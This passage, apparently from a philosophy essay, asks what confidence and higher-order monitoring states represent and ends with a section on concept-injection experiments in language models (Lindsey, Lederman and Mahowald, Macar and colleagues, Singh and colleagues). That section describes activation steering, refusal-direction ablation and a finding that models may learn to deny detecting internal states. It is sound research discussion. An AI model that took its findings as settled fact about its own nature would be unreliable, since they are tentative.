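| Strength of the stimulus | After a correct choice | After an error |
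|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.29 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 2.06 | 0.37 |

When the stimulus is strong, noise can produce an error only by pushing X across zero, and it rarely pushes X much further. So the rat is least confident when it gets an easy mixture wrong, even if its brain bases both the choice and the confidence on the same evidence. Kepecs and colleagues conclude that relatively simple operations can estimate confidence, and that estimating it may be a basic part of making decisions.

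The waiting behaviour suggests another possible content for the signal, "a reward is coming". Waiting is useful only if a reward is coming, so a theory that derives content from the success of behaviour has a reason to choose this one. Kepecs and colleagues argue that learned associations between odours and outcomes cannot easily explain the firing. If they are right, the brain calculates the signal from the quality of the evidence on each trial. But this concerns how the brain produces the signal, and a signal produced from an inner state can still be about a future reward. The case for an inner content was stronger for the dopamine signal, because the brain uses that signal to correct an inner estimate.

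It would help to know whether confidence is a separate state. Fleming and Daw cite a study in which Komura and colleagues temporarily shut down neurons in the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus, while monkeys judged motion. The monkeys declined more tests but judged the motion as well as before. Fleming and Daw say that inactivating the orbitofrontal cortex in rodents has produced similar results. But Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, find that neurons in the monkey parietal cortex that accumulate evidence for a choice also carry information about whether the choice will be correct.

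These results are compatible, since one region could read confidence from another. But even if two regions do different jobs, the later one may not be about the earlier one. The later one might instead estimate the chance of a reward, and it would still be separate from the region that makes the choice.

### Judging a memory by its familiarity

People also make judgements of learning, which are judgements about how likely they are to recall something they have just studied. Asher Koriat's 1997 work is a standard source for the idea that these judgements depend on cues. According to Singh and colleagues, apparent insight into one's memory can come from shallow cues such as familiarity, without any access to the memory trace.

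Suppose a student rereads a page of Spanish vocabulary until every word looks familiar. She feels sure she will remember the words, but she has hardly practised recalling their meanings and will forget most of them. Rereading has strengthened her feeling of familiarity much more than her memory. Over a whole term, the two may still correlate well, because studying usually increases both. But the memory trace need not cause the feeling, since studying could have produced each separately.

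A judgement can use a cue and be about something else, so the student's judgement need not be about familiarity just because it relies on familiarity. Seeing depth also depends on cues, such as shading and perspective, and hardly anybody concludes that we see only shading. If the student's judgement meant only "this looks familiar", it would be accurate, and there would be nothing wrong with her confidence.

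The best reason to call the student's judgement a mistake is how she uses it. She stops studying the words she feels sure of and spends more time on the rest. This works only if she will remember the words she feels sure of, so familiarity is too proximal to be what the judgement is about. However, the same reasoning might support reading the judgement as "I will recall this word in the exam" instead of "my memory of this word is strong". Future recall is a more distant effect of the memory, so the judgement could still fail to be about the memory itself.

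Evidence about how people combine cues could help show whether the underlying signal is about memory. Suppose people discounted familiarity when they had reason to think it was misleading, such as after reading a word many times, and relied instead on whether they could recall the word's meaning. Their judgements would then stay in line with their memory as the cues varied, just as perceived size stays in line with an object's actual size as its distance changes. If their judgements followed familiarity regardless, there would be less reason to say that the signal was about memory, whatever their words meant.

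### Estimating the noise in a percept

In the formula above, calculating confidence requires both the value of X and σ, the amount of internal noise. A state that stores an estimate of σ is a better candidate than the confidence itself for being about a percept, because it concerns how much the percept varies.

Peters and Azimi Asrari propose that the brain arrives at this estimate in a roughly Bayesian way. It has a momentary estimate of how noisy the percept is, and it also has learned expectations about how noisy such percepts tend to be. It then combines the two:

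P(noise | momentary estimate) ∝ P(momentary estimate | noise) × P(noise).

Suppose that s is 1, the true noise is 2 and X is 1. The probability that the dots are drifting right is then 0.62. Suppose also that the brain's momentary estimate of the noise is correct, but the brain expects a noise level of 1. If it gives the two values equal weight, it will settle on 1.5. Its confidence will then be 0.71, which is too high, even though nothing went wrong with X or with the momentary estimate.

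A study by Winter and Peters gives this idea some support. They suggested that people have expectations about how noisy vision is at the centre and edges of the visual field, and that simple errors in those expectations could explain why people's reported uncertainty did not match their performance. In such a case, we have a standard for saying that a state misrepresents the noise in a percept, and that standard does not depend on how sure the person feels.

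But a noisy stimulus can have the same effect as a noisy percept. Fog and tiredness both make it harder to judge how far away a car is, and an estimate that didn't distinguish between them might be about viewing conditions in general. An experimenter could add variation to the stimulus in one condition and internal noise in another, and match the conditions for accuracy. A neural signal that responded only to the internal noise would be a much better candidate for representing the percept's reliability.

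Peters and Azimi Asrari point out that most methods for measuring uncertainty in the brain don't measure a representation of that uncertainty. One method, TAFKAP, estimates from brain scans how uncertain a person's visual system is about the tilt of a pattern, using a model of how visual cortex responds to tilted patterns. With an earlier version of the method, researchers found that people's choices varied more when this uncertainty was greater. This shows that first-order uncertainty affects choices, as it would in the first-order model. To find a representation *of* that uncertainty, researchers would also have to measure the person's own estimate of it and find neural activity that followed the estimate when it differed from the uncertainty itself.

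*Task-optimized models of sensory uncertainty reproduce human confidence judgments* compares people's confidence about where a sound came from with the uncertainty in a model trained to locate sounds. The model's uncertainty is spread over possible *locations*, so its content is about the world. According to the paper's title, this uncertainty reproduces human confidence judgments, which suggests that they can be modeled without a representation of the perceptual state itself.

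Peters and Azimi Asrari have a more ambitious proposal for finding learned expectations about noise. They use brain scans of people who learned, by trial and error, to bring their brain activity closer to a target pattern that nobody had described to them. They train a generative AI model on a similar task, removing noise from the patterns, and then examine what it has learned about the noise. The results captured differences in how well people did the task. This is suggestive, but it relies on the assumption that people solve the task by learning about their own noise. They might instead repeat whatever earned a reward, as earlier researchers proposed.

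### Telling perception from imagination

Besides strength and noise, a monitoring state might represent whether a percept came from the outside world or from the brain itself. Perceptual reality monitoring, the theory of hallucination mentioned earlier, posits a mechanism that does this and also estimates how strong the percept is. Peters and Azimi Asrari compare the mechanism's task to that of a generative adversarial network, a pair of AI models in which one produces fake images and the other tries to tell them from real ones.

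This target separates the inner and outer readings much better than confidence does. Suppose the mechanism has marked a percept of red as coming from outside.

| Situation | "There is something red out there" | "This percept came from outside" |
|---|---|---|
| She sees a red wall | Accurate | Accurate |
| She hallucinates red while facing a white wall | Inaccurate | Inaccurate |
| She sees a white wall as red because of the lighting | Inaccurate | Accurate |
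| She hallucinates red in the dark while facing a red wall | Accurate | Inaccurate |

The last row requires a coincidence, but the third row describes an ordinary illusion. If the mechanism still marked such percepts as external when the person knew that the wall was white, this would be some evidence that it represents their source. The evidence would not be conclusive, because the mechanism might be unable to use what she knows.

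The mechanism's reliance on cues raises a harder problem. If percepts from outside tend to be stronger and more detailed than imagined ones, the mechanism could simply be detecting strong, detailed percepts. Vivid imagery would then activate it without any malfunction. This would be a mistake only if the mechanism's function is to detect the source, which depends on what shaped it. In a generative adversarial network, the second model is trained on images labelled real or fake, so its output fairly clearly concerns where an image came from.

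The brain gets less direct feedback. Someone who reaches for a hallucinated cup learns that there is no cup, but this might only improve her detection of cups. A record of having tried to imagine a cup would be more useful, since it concerns the source of the percept. She would presumably have no such record for hallucinations she did not intend.

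## Higher-order thoughts about perceptions: which perception, and what if there is none?

A confidence signal can be useful whether it is about a percept, some drifting dots or a coming reward. But higher-order theories of consciousness can explain why a percept is conscious only if the monitoring state M is about that percept, rather than about the wall or a relay.

Higher-order theories start from the claim that we are suitably aware of our conscious states, which David Rosenthal calls the transitivity principle. Weisberg (2020) explains that learning about a state second-hand doesn't count. A person may believe a friend who tells her that she is angry while her anger stays unconscious. For the anger to be conscious, her awareness of it has to seem direct to her. The principle isn't circular, because higher-order theorists explain this awareness as a kind of representation, and people can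 represent things unconsciously.

David Armstrong and William Lycan modelled the awareness on perception, as a kind of inner scanning. Rosenthal thinks M is a thought with a content like "I, myself, am seeing a red ball". He argues that perception has its own qualities, such as colours and smells, and that we never find a second set that belongs to our awareness of the first. The thought is usually unconscious, and it becomes conscious only when a further thought is about it. This stops a regress in which every conscious state would need another conscious state above it.

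### What the theory takes for granted

An old objection, the problem of the rock, shows how much depends on what M is about. Being aware of a rock does not make the rock conscious, so why should being aware of a percept make the percept conscious? Weisberg and Rosenthal (2025) give two replies in their survey of these theories. The first is that M ascribes a state to the person herself, and nobody can ascribe a "rock state" to herself. The second is that mental states, unlike rocks, are in a position to trigger M. The second reply helps with a variant of the objection that replaces the rock with a liver. A person can think that she is metabolising bilirubin, but her liver is not in a position to trigger that thought in a way that seems direct.

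Neither reply rules out the relay. It is a state of the person, and it is better placed than the percept to trigger M because it comes later in the chain. If M were about the relay, the theory would apparently have to count the relay as conscious. A defender could say that the relay is not a mental state. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why M is about the mental state further back rather than the non-mental one next to it.

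The inner-sense version faces the problem especially directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Peter Carruthers's argument that an inner scanner would have to be a physical device that detects physical events in the brain. It is hard to see how such a device could detect an experience *as* an experience, so it would have to infer from those events which experience was occurring. Carruthers concludes that the scanner would be almost as complex as the visual system, and he sees no plausible explanation of why it would have evolved.

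His premise also suggests that M might represent only the neural events. But vision depends on detecting light, and most people think it represents surfaces. If a theory of content can explain why vision represents surfaces, it might also explain why a scanner represents experiences. So the scanner's reliance on neural events is not a special reason to deny that M is about F.

### Whatever percept fits the description

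According to Weisberg, the thoughts in Rosenthal's theory use concepts to describe their targets. On the simplest view, a thought with the content "I am seeing a red ball" is about whichever of the person's states fits that description. A description can pick out something that has no causal link to the person using it. For example, "the oldest person in Peru" picks somebody out even if the speaker has never heard of her.

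This makes the route to M unimportant. Rosenthal allows unconscious inference to produce the thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes someone who unconsciously notices the spring in her step and the smile on her face, and so comes to think that she is cheerful. On Rosenthal's view, her cheerfulness is then conscious. The relays include her legs and her face, but the thought is not about either, because neither is a state of feeling cheerful.

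A relay inside the visual system is harder to exclude. If a late stage of visual processing also represents a red ball, it may fit the description as well as the percept does. To exclude it, the theorist would have to say more about what counts as seeing.

The content of the concepts in the description also needs explaining. "I am seeing red" picks out a percept only if the concept *seeing* is about seeing. Percepts presumably trigger this concept through relays, so one can ask why it is not about the relays. Sebastián and Artiga's doubts about correlation apply to the concept just as they apply to a single state. So description explains how a particular thought reaches its target only if something else has already fixed what the thinker's concepts are about.

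Ned Block objects that a description may fit too many percepts. Suppose someone thinks for two seconds that she is seeing green, and has two percepts of green during that time. Suppose also that only one of them is conscious, as the timing of a button press would have shown if we had asked her to press when she saw green. The thought fits both percepts equally well. The theorist could add the time to the content of the thought, but two percepts could occur at the same time.

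Percepts of red might differ in shade, but people have concepts for very few of the roughly one million colours they can discriminate. A thought about seeing red will therefore usually fit many percepts. Rosenthal replies that comparative concepts such as *lighter than* let us describe far more shades than we have names for. Such descriptions narrow the range of percepts that a thought fits, although Block doubts that ordinary higher-order thoughts contain anything so elaborate.

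Block's most realistic example relies on evidence that people have two visual systems, a "ventral" one that recognises objects and a "dorsal" one that guides movement. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a patient, D.F., with damage to both temporal lobes. She performed at chance when identifying the orientation of a slot, but almost normally when posting a letter through it. Some part of her visual system was evidently representing the orientation, although she does not seem to have been conscious of it.

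In most people, the ventral and dorsal systems often represent the same event at once. Someone may have a percept of a round object moving up in each system, and her thought that she is seeing a round object moving up fits both. But Block thinks only the ventral percept is conscious. A defender of the higher-order theory could say that both are conscious, or that there is no fact about which one is. Neither answer is attractive if the evidence from patients like D.F. is right.

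This example matters more than the imaginary ones, because Rosenthal offers his theory as an empirical hypothesis and does not think merely imaginable counterexamples threaten it. His best reply is probably that the two percepts differ in some respect that the thought captures. He could also say that the dorsal state is not a case of *seeing*. But if "seeing" just means conscious seeing, the theory would explain consciousness by appealing to a thought about consciousness.

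### Whatever percept set off the thought

The obvious repair is to make the thought about the percept that caused it. If only one of the two percepts of green caused the thought, only that one is its target. The Stanford Encyclopedia's definition of this kind of theory includes such a condition, requiring that a conscious state actually cause the thought about it.

Block answers with a case in which one state causes a higher-order thought but the thought describes another. A person has a visual percept of crimson and, at the same time, an unconscious representation of the smell of vomit. The percept causes her to think that she is smelling vomit, while the representation of the smell causes no higher-order state. If the cause determines which state the thought is about, her percept of crimson is conscious and her representation of the smell is not, although she experiences the percept as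 if it were a smell. If the description determines which state the thought is about, the representation of the smell is conscious, although it did nothing to produce the thought.

A theorist could require that the target both cause the thought and fit it. Block says a restriction on content brings back the original problem with descriptions. His objection seems too quick, because the combined rule can distinguish between the two percepts of green, which a description cannot do. But in the crimson case nothing satisfies the combined rule. The theorist then has to say what it is like for a person to think she is smelling vomit when her thought has no target.

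Hakwan Lau and Axel Cleeremans avoid the mismatch by giving M no perceptual content of its own. Lau sometimes calls M a pointer to the first-order state. M adds an estimate of how reliable that state is as a guide to the world, much as in perceptual reality monitoring. M cannot misrepresent a percept of crimson as a percept of a smell, because it doesn't represent the percept as being of anything in particular, though its estimate of reliability can still be wrong.

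However, a causal link does not determine which of its causes M is about. The wall, the percept and the relay all helped to set M off. The nearest cause is the relay and the most distant is something well beyond the wall, so neither is the percept. "The percept that set it off" picks out the right cause, but only by adding a description, so the theorist must again explain what makes M about percepts in particular.

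In a computer, a pointer is a stored address, and what it points to depends on what the program fetches when it uses that address, not on how the address got there. A pointer in the brain might work similarly. Suppose that M lets the percept guide decisions when the percept is reliable and holds it back otherwise. That would be a reason to say that M is about the percept, just as the dopamine signal's effect on a stored estimate is a reason to say that the signal is about that estimate. If M only ever adjusted the relay, the same reasoning would favour saying that M is about the relay. The question is therefore partly empirical, but to answer it we would need evidence about what M does, not only about what activates it.

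### Keeping the percept inside the thought

The distance would disappear if the percept were part of the higher-order state. In the simplest version of this idea, a percept of red represents both red and itself. Coleman (2015), in *Quotational higher-order thought theory*, endorses Uriah Kriegel's objection that our best scientific accounts of representation rely on causes, and nothing causes itself.

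Kriegel instead divides the conscious state into a sensory part and a part that represents the sensory part. By representing one part directly, the state represents the whole indirectly, as a painting of the front of a house represents the house. He suggests that the brain might do this by synchronising a representation of redness in the visual area V4 with a representation in the prefrontal cortex of an increased firing rate in V4. But a state that represents a firing rate is like a postal scale, which responds only to a letter's weight and not to what the letter says. There are also presumably relays between V4 and the prefrontal cortex, and calling the two representations parts of one state does not explain why the prefrontal part is about the percept rather than about one of the relays.

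Carruthers has proposed a version with no separate M. In his view, a percept is conscious if it is available to a system that can think about experiences. He combines this with Millikan's idea that a state's content depends on what the systems that use it can do with it, and concludes that a percept of green that is available to such a system also represents that the person is having an experience of green. The same state then has both contents, so there is no chain between them to get wrong. Weisberg objects that being disposed to notice something is not the same as being aware of it. For example, you could have noticed the feeling in your big toe a minute ago, but you probably didn't.

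Coleman thinks the percept and the thought should be related as a quoted word is to the sentence that quotes it. M is a frame with a gap, roughly "This state is present: '…'", and the percept itself fills the gap. When we report what someone said by repeating the words or playing a recording, the repetition or recording stands for the original utterance. If we could go back and present the utterance itself, nothing would need to stand for it. According to Coleman, M makes a person aware of her percept in this last way, by presenting the percept itself. The frame has no colour in its content, so all the colour in the experience comes from the percept.

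On this view, no relay separates M from its target. But something must still put the percept inside the frame rather than merely connect the two. If a relay carried a copy of the percept forward and the frame closed around the copy, the person would be aware of the copy. Coleman suggests that the percept typically causes the frame to embed it, and that the two are one state because together they have a new power to display the percept to other systems in the brain. He admits that he has no detailed account of how this works. So he has replaced the question of what M represents with the question of which state is part of M. That may be easier to investigate, but answering it would require a much clearer idea of what it is for one brain state to contain another.

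Quotation requires the percept to be present, because an empty frame is not a complete thought. A frame also cannot get its percept wrong. Many philosophers hold that a state that could never be wrong is not a representation, and Coleman's account is consistent with this view because he does not claim that M represents the percept. He allows for mistakes later, when people think about their experiences. A patient who expects pain may feel the cold of the dentist's needle and briefly take it for pain. That judgement does represent the sensation but does not contain it, so it needs some other link to its target. Quotation could therefore explain what makes a percept conscious and still leave the distality problem unsolved for every judgement about percepts.

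### Misdescribed percepts and missing ones

Suppose someone thinks that she is seeing red. Weisberg calls her thought accurate if she is seeing red, inaccurate if she is seeing green, and empty if she is in no visual state at all. Whether a thought is inaccurate or empty depends on what fixes its target, as the table shows.

| What the person perceives | Target if description fixes it | Target if cause fixes it | Target if both are required |
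|---|---|---|---|
| Only red, which causes the thought | The percept of red | The percept of red | The percept of red |
| Only green, which causes the thought | None | The percept of green | None |
| Red and green, but green causes the thought | The percept of red | The percept of green | None |
| Nothing | None | None | None |

A person who sees only green might think she is seeing another color. If description alone fixes what her thought is about, the thought is false about her, but it doesn't misdescribe her percept of green because it isn't about that percept. If cause fixes what the thought is about, she has a false thought about her percept of green.

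This affects an objection to inner-sense theory that the Stanford Encyclopedia credits to Scott Sturgeon. If there were an inner sense, it could malfunction, so a percept of red might cause a higher-order percept with the content *seems orange*. The person would then judge both that the wall is red and that it seems orange, but nobody ever appears to be in this position. In this example, the higher-order percept is mistaken about the percept of red only if being caused by that percept is enough to make it about that percept.

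The distality problem is separate from the problem of absent targets, which asks what a person experiences when the state her thought is supposed to be about is missing. Someone could solve the distality problem by explaining in terms of function why M is about percepts, and still not know whether M would produce an experience by itself.

Rosenthal answers the second problem by arguing that the missing percept makes no difference to what the person experiences. On his view, consciousness concerns how her mental life appears to her, and her higher-order thought determines that. If she thinks, in the right way, that she is seeing red, then it is like seeing red for her, whether or not the percept exists. Weisberg compares this to the sense in which Macbeth is aware of a dagger that isn't there. He adds that we find such errors hard to believe in partly because we cannot check for them. We can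 check what we see by touching it, but we have no second inner sense with which to check our awareness of our own mental states.

Whether this answer is available depends on how M refers to its target, because M must have the content *seeing red* even when there is no percept. A description has that content but a bare pointer doesn't, so a pointer theorist can't use M alone to explain an experience of red when the percept is missing. An empty quotational frame is even less able to explain the experience.

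Rosenthal's answer also partly weakens the crimson case. He can say that the person has an experience of smelling vomit because that is how her mental life appears to her, and that it matters little which percept we call the target of her higher-order thought. Coleman cites Richard Brown's distinction between "relational" theories, which explain how we become conscious of our percepts, and "non-relational" ones, which explain only how our mental lives appear to us. A non-relational theory doesn't need the thought to have a target, but it still needs the thought to mean *I am seeing red* and not *there is red* or *the relay is active*, so the distality problem remains for the concepts in the thought.

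Many critics think this leaves the percept with no role. Karen Neander made this objection in 1998, and Block has developed it. Suppose someone has a percept of a red bus and a thought that she is seeing a blue one. If she experiences red, the thought seems to make no difference to her experience, and if she experiences blue, the percept seems to make none. Rosenthal accepts that her experience would match the thought.

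Block also argues that the theory contradicts itself. The theory holds that a suitable thought is enough for a conscious state, and that a state is conscious only if a suitable thought is about it. In the empty case there is a thought, so there should be a conscious state, but no state exists for the thought to be about. Coleman replies that Rosenthal never accepted the second claim in that form. Rosenthal holds only that a percept that *already exists* needs a suitable thought to become conscious. Weisberg (2011) replies that the theory accounts for the sense of "what it's like" that matters, and that the apparent incoherence comes from Block's notion of "what it's like".

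The charge that the percept is idle seems stronger than the charge of contradiction, and how much it damages the theory depends on what the theory is meant to explain. *The Consciousness Paradox*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by Rocco Gennaro, uses Block's distinction between "ambitious" theories, which aim to explain what it is like to have an experience, and "modest" ones, which aim to explain some other kind of consciousness. A modest theorist can say that the percept accounts for what the experience is like.

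Coleman goes further, arguing that on Rosenthal's theory we are never conscious of our percepts, even when they exist. He imagines someone pressing a rabbit-shaped figure up into a sheet of velvet, so that an observer sees a rabbit-shaped bulge. If the velvet is stiff enough to keep its shape when the figure is removed, she sees what she saw before, so she was never seeing the figure. Similarly, if M continued after the percept had gone, the person's experience would be the same.

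The example shows that, on this theory, the percept does not itself appear in experience, but M may still have been about it. Someone who doesn't know that a friend has died can go on thinking about him, and his death doesn't show that her thoughts were never about him. Coleman wants us to have a closer relation to our percepts than thoughts usually have to their objects. This is reasonable to want from a theory of consciousness, but solving the distality problem doesn't require it.

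Weisberg considers two ways to deny that a thought could ever be empty. One is that the thought always refers to the person who has it, and she always exists. This is true, but it guarantees a target only for "I", not for the part of the thought that is about the percept. The other is that the person will always be in some state for the thought to misdescribe, even if that state is only the thought itself. This reply lacks a needed account of what fixes a thought's target. The mere presence of a pain in one's foot does not make a thought about seeing red a thought about that pain. If a thought could be about any available state, it would be hard to deny that M is often about the relay.

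Other defenders try to limit how often the problem arises. Feedback from lower to higher areas might be necessary to keep M active, so that an empty thought would soon die out. Weisberg admits that this leaves open what explains the person's experience in the ordinary case. Gennaro holds that a conscious state has both a percept and a thought as parts, so it cannot exist if either is missing. Coleman objects that the way the two parts work doesn't explain why the experience needs both. A causal theory supports Gennaro's conclusion better, because it already requires a percept to produce the thought.

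Lau and Brown think there may be real cases of missing percepts. They point to people with damage to the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area for vision, who have vivid hallucinations even in the parts of the visual field that the damaged tissue used to serve. In their view, any first-order state is absent or too weak to account for these experiences. Block replies that in all three reports they cite, the damage was only partial, and that activity in later visual areas might be enough for a percept.

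The two sides partly disagree about which link in the chain M is about. If M is about activity in the primary visual cortex, the damage may have removed its target. If M is about a percept of motion that depends on a later area, that percept may still occur, and the person may be having an ordinary hallucination with an accurate thought about it.

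## Language models asked whether a thought was injected

Researchers can read and change every number a language model computes, so they can produce an internal state without its usual cause and record everything that happens between that state and the model's report of it. Neuroscientists can rarely do the first with a percept and cannot do the second. In concept injection, an experimenter adds a vector that encodes a concept, such as *bread*, to a model's activations while it runs, and asks whether the model detects an injected thought. Some models sometimes answer yes after an injection and almost never do without one. It is much less clear which link in the causal chain that answer is about.

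### From a vector to a sentence

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token's position, the model has a long list of numbers called activations. Each layer uses these numbers to compute amounts that it adds to them. Layers can also bring in information from earlier positions. The list after the last layer determines the probability of each possible next token. The model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

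Lindsey obtained vectors for 50 words. For each word, he recorded a model's activations at one layer after a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for the same request with other words. To inject the concept, he changed the activations h at that layer to

h + αv,

where v is the vector and α is the strength of the injection.

Ordinarily, the model reads text about bread, which is the object O, and this produces a first-order state F that represents bread. The later layers are relays, and if the model has a monitoring state M, it is presumably somewhere among them. An injection produces F, or something close to it, with no text about bread. Like a hallucination of red, it can therefore help determine whether M is about O or about something inside the model, but not whether M is about F or about a relay.

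### Lindsey's experiment

Lindsey tested nine Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1, along with variants trained to avoid refusals. Lindsey told each model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so on half of the trials, then asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. A trial counted as a success if the model responded coherently, said it detected a thought before mentioning the injected word, and named the right concept.

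Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials when the injection was made about two-thirds of the way through its layers at the most effective strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models claimed to detect one. Some of the variants often did, and so did models trained only to predict text.

The experiment addresses Lindsey's first three criteria (accuracy, causal dependence and an internal route) fairly directly. The fourth, that the report come from a metacognitive representation of the state, is harder to meet. Suppose an experimenter stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love", and asks what it is thinking about. The model might begin with the usual "I am thinking about" and then say "love" because of the stimulation. Its answer would be true, but the model would not have recognised anything about its own state before finishing the sentence.

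Asking a yes-or-no question makes it less likely that the vector produces the report directly, because an urge to say "bread" does not by itself produce a "yes". Morris and Plunkett think detection is the strongest existing test of whether a report depends on the inner state, since a vector for bread has no direct connection to the idea of an injection. Lindsey infers that the model must somehow have registered a fact about its state, perhaps only that the state was unusual in the context, but he counts this only as indirect evidence of metacognitive representation.

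Getting from a state that represents bread to the answer "yes" takes an extra step, but that step may not involve a state *about* the bread state. For example, the model could apply a rule that outputs "yes" whenever activations are large.

Lindsey ruled out some simpler explanations. Injections did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no. The model might also have claimed detection as an excuse to talk about the concept, so in another version he told it that it could discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. It still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials. He also injected concepts while models read an unrelated sentence. They could often name the injected concept when he asked what word they were thinking about, and copy the sentence exactly when he asked for that instead, so the injection had not simply replaced the sentence with imaginary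 text about the concept.

### Detecting something without knowing what

In Lindsey's successful trials, the model both noticed an injection and named the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, measure the two abilities separately. They injected 821 concepts into two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for detection, Qwen claimed to detect an injection in 53.9% of its coherent responses and Llama in 31.7%. Neither model claimed to detect one in a few dozen trials without an injection. But neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer.

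"Apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong answers and was also Llama's most common wrong answer. Wrong guesses tended to be concrete, pleasant things, whatever concept was injected. When the injection was in certain layers of Qwen, wrong guesses came about 12 words into the response, while right ones took between 15 and 43 words. Stopping the injection before the response began hardly affected detection, but for injections in later layers, it made the model mention the concept far less often. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that a model detects that something is unusual without detecting what it is, and names the right concept only because the continuing injection pushes it to talk about that concept.

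This is good evidence that the state behind "yes" does not make the concept available for report, but weaker evidence that the state is insensitive to the concept, as they sometimes put it. The dopamine signal depends on the stored estimate and is plausibly about it, even though nobody could recover the estimate from the signal alone. A detector might likewise respond to a mismatch between a bread state and a conversation about something else, and pass on only that there was a mismatch.

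Still, the finding makes it harder to credit M with the content "I am thinking about bread". If M means only "something unusual is going on in me", it also fails Shea's test for metarepresentation, because it is about another state but not about that state's *content*.

Some of the "yes" answers may not involve monitoring. Lederman and Mahowald also asked the models whether *another* model had received an injection. At many layers, injected models answered yes to this about as often as to the question about themselves. Even at a layer and injection strength where the two rates differed clearly, Qwen answered yes in 29% of coherent responses when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered yes to the original question more often than to any of these others, so the effect is probably real at that layer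 and strength, but part of it is a tendency to agree with strange suggestions.

The results of other replications also depend on the prompt. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes one by Victor Godet, who found that injections pushed the model Mistral-22B towards "yes" about as strongly when he asked whether 1 + 1 = 3 as when he asked whether a thought had been injected. The model still did better than chance on a version of the task without yes-or-no answers.

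In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel and colleagues confined the injection to an earlier turn of the conversation, so detection had to rely on states stored from that turn. A Qwen model detected only 0.3% of these injections by default, but 39.9% when the prompt included accurate information about how introspection might work.

### The relays inside the model

Macar and colleagues, including Lindsey, traced how the injected vector affects the answer in Gemma3-27B, a 62-layer model. They injected concepts at layer 37 and studied features, which are activation patterns that researchers can extract and often label by the kind of text that activates them.

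They found two kinds of feature between the injection and the answer:

- "Evidence carriers" are most common just after the injection and become more active as it gets stronger. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and different concepts activate different ones. Some fit the concept, such as a geological feature for *granite*, while others go with interjections or changes of topic.
- "Gates" appear from layer 45 onwards and push the model towards "no". They are most active when there is no injection, and the carriers suppress them.

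On this account, the model outputs "yes" when the carriers suppress the gates enough to remove the default "no". When Macar and colleagues reset the gates to their usual no-injection values, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Resetting the carriers roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate.

There are many relays, so we can ask whether the gates are about the carriers or about something further back. Because so many carriers affect the same gates, it would be odd to say that the gates are about any one of them. By Dretske's reasoning about many routes, the gates would be about the carriers' common cause, although a critic can again reply that the gates are about the whole list of carriers, joined by "or".

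The constancy test proposed for the frog also gives some evidence here. If the gates represented the concept state, we might expect them to compensate when something disturbs the relays. Resetting just the top 5% of carriers substantially raised the gate's activity, so the gate did not compensate much. But it may have had nothing to compensate with. Vision also stops when both eyes are covered, and we still take it to be about objects.

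The gates may not be monitors. Many are active on text that contains or leads up to a negative answer, whatever the question. A gate could therefore mean something like "the answer is no", which is about the question and not about the model. The combined activity of the carriers would then be the better candidate for M, although it is hard to think of this as one state with one content.

A model's answer also doesn't always reflect what happens in its earlier layers. Lederman and Mahowald found that when a thought was injected but the model said no, the middle layers often favoured "yes" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than in trials without an injection, before later layers reversed this. Macar and colleagues found that removing the activation pattern behind refusals raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% at a lower injection strength, and its false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%.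 They suggest that models learn during training to deny having thoughts, and that this hides some of what the models detect.

### Pushing the concept through the prompt

In all these experiments, the injected trials are also the unusual trials, so a model that detected only that something was unusual would give the same answers as one that detected injections. Singh and colleagues therefore added a "gaslight" condition, in which they left the activations unchanged but opened the prompt by insisting, for about twenty sentences, that the model is obsessed with a concept and must bring it up.

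Their two-way test allows only two answers, injection or no injection. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern but also labelled gaslight trials as injections. Here is how often three other models reported an injection.

| Model | Nothing done | Real injection | Gaslight prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |

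Gemma reported an injection more than four times as often when the prompt pushed a concept as when the experimenters injected one. However, the two-way test had no option for reporting that the prompt was strange. Someone who sees a dog and has to answer either "cat" or "nothing" may well say "cat", even if dogs and cats look different to her.

The three-way test adds "prompt manipulation" as a possible answer, so this excuse no longer applies. Singh and colleagues used two wordings, a plain instruction and a short conversation. With the instruction, Llama-3.1-70B scored near chance and tended to report an injection, while Qwen-3-32B mostly reported that nothing had happened. With the conversation, Llama-3.1-70B answered as follows.

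| What happened | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Real injection | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Gaslight prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Singh and colleagues emphasise the middle row, where the model labels real injections "injection" and "prompt manipulation" about equally often, which is a clear failure to tell the two apart. But the columns show that the model said "injection" more than twice as often after a real injection as after a gaslight prompt. If the three kinds of trial were equally common, 58% of the trials it called injections would be real ones, compared with 33% by guessing. The model also reported *some* manipulation on 78% of injection trials but only 45% of gaslight trials. One explanation is that the model detects only how unusual its state is, and that injections in this setting disturb it more than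 prompts do. Rates also varied a lot between concepts, so small differences may not mean much.

The injection layer could also matter. Singh and colleagues reported each model's best setting, which for the main results with Llama-3.1-70B was layer 2, although they searched as far as layer 79. A vector injected at layer 2 enters almost where the words do, so the rest of the model could plausibly treat it much like a word. Lindsey's effect, by contrast, was strongest two-thirds of the way through Opus 4.1. Singh and colleagues could not run their test on that model, so we do not know whether it would have passed.

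### What "yes" could mean

A state that makes a model say yes after an injection could have at least five different contents. The table shows when each would be accurate, assuming that adding a vector makes the activations larger unless the experimenter corrects for this, and that the gaslight prompt leaves them at their usual size.

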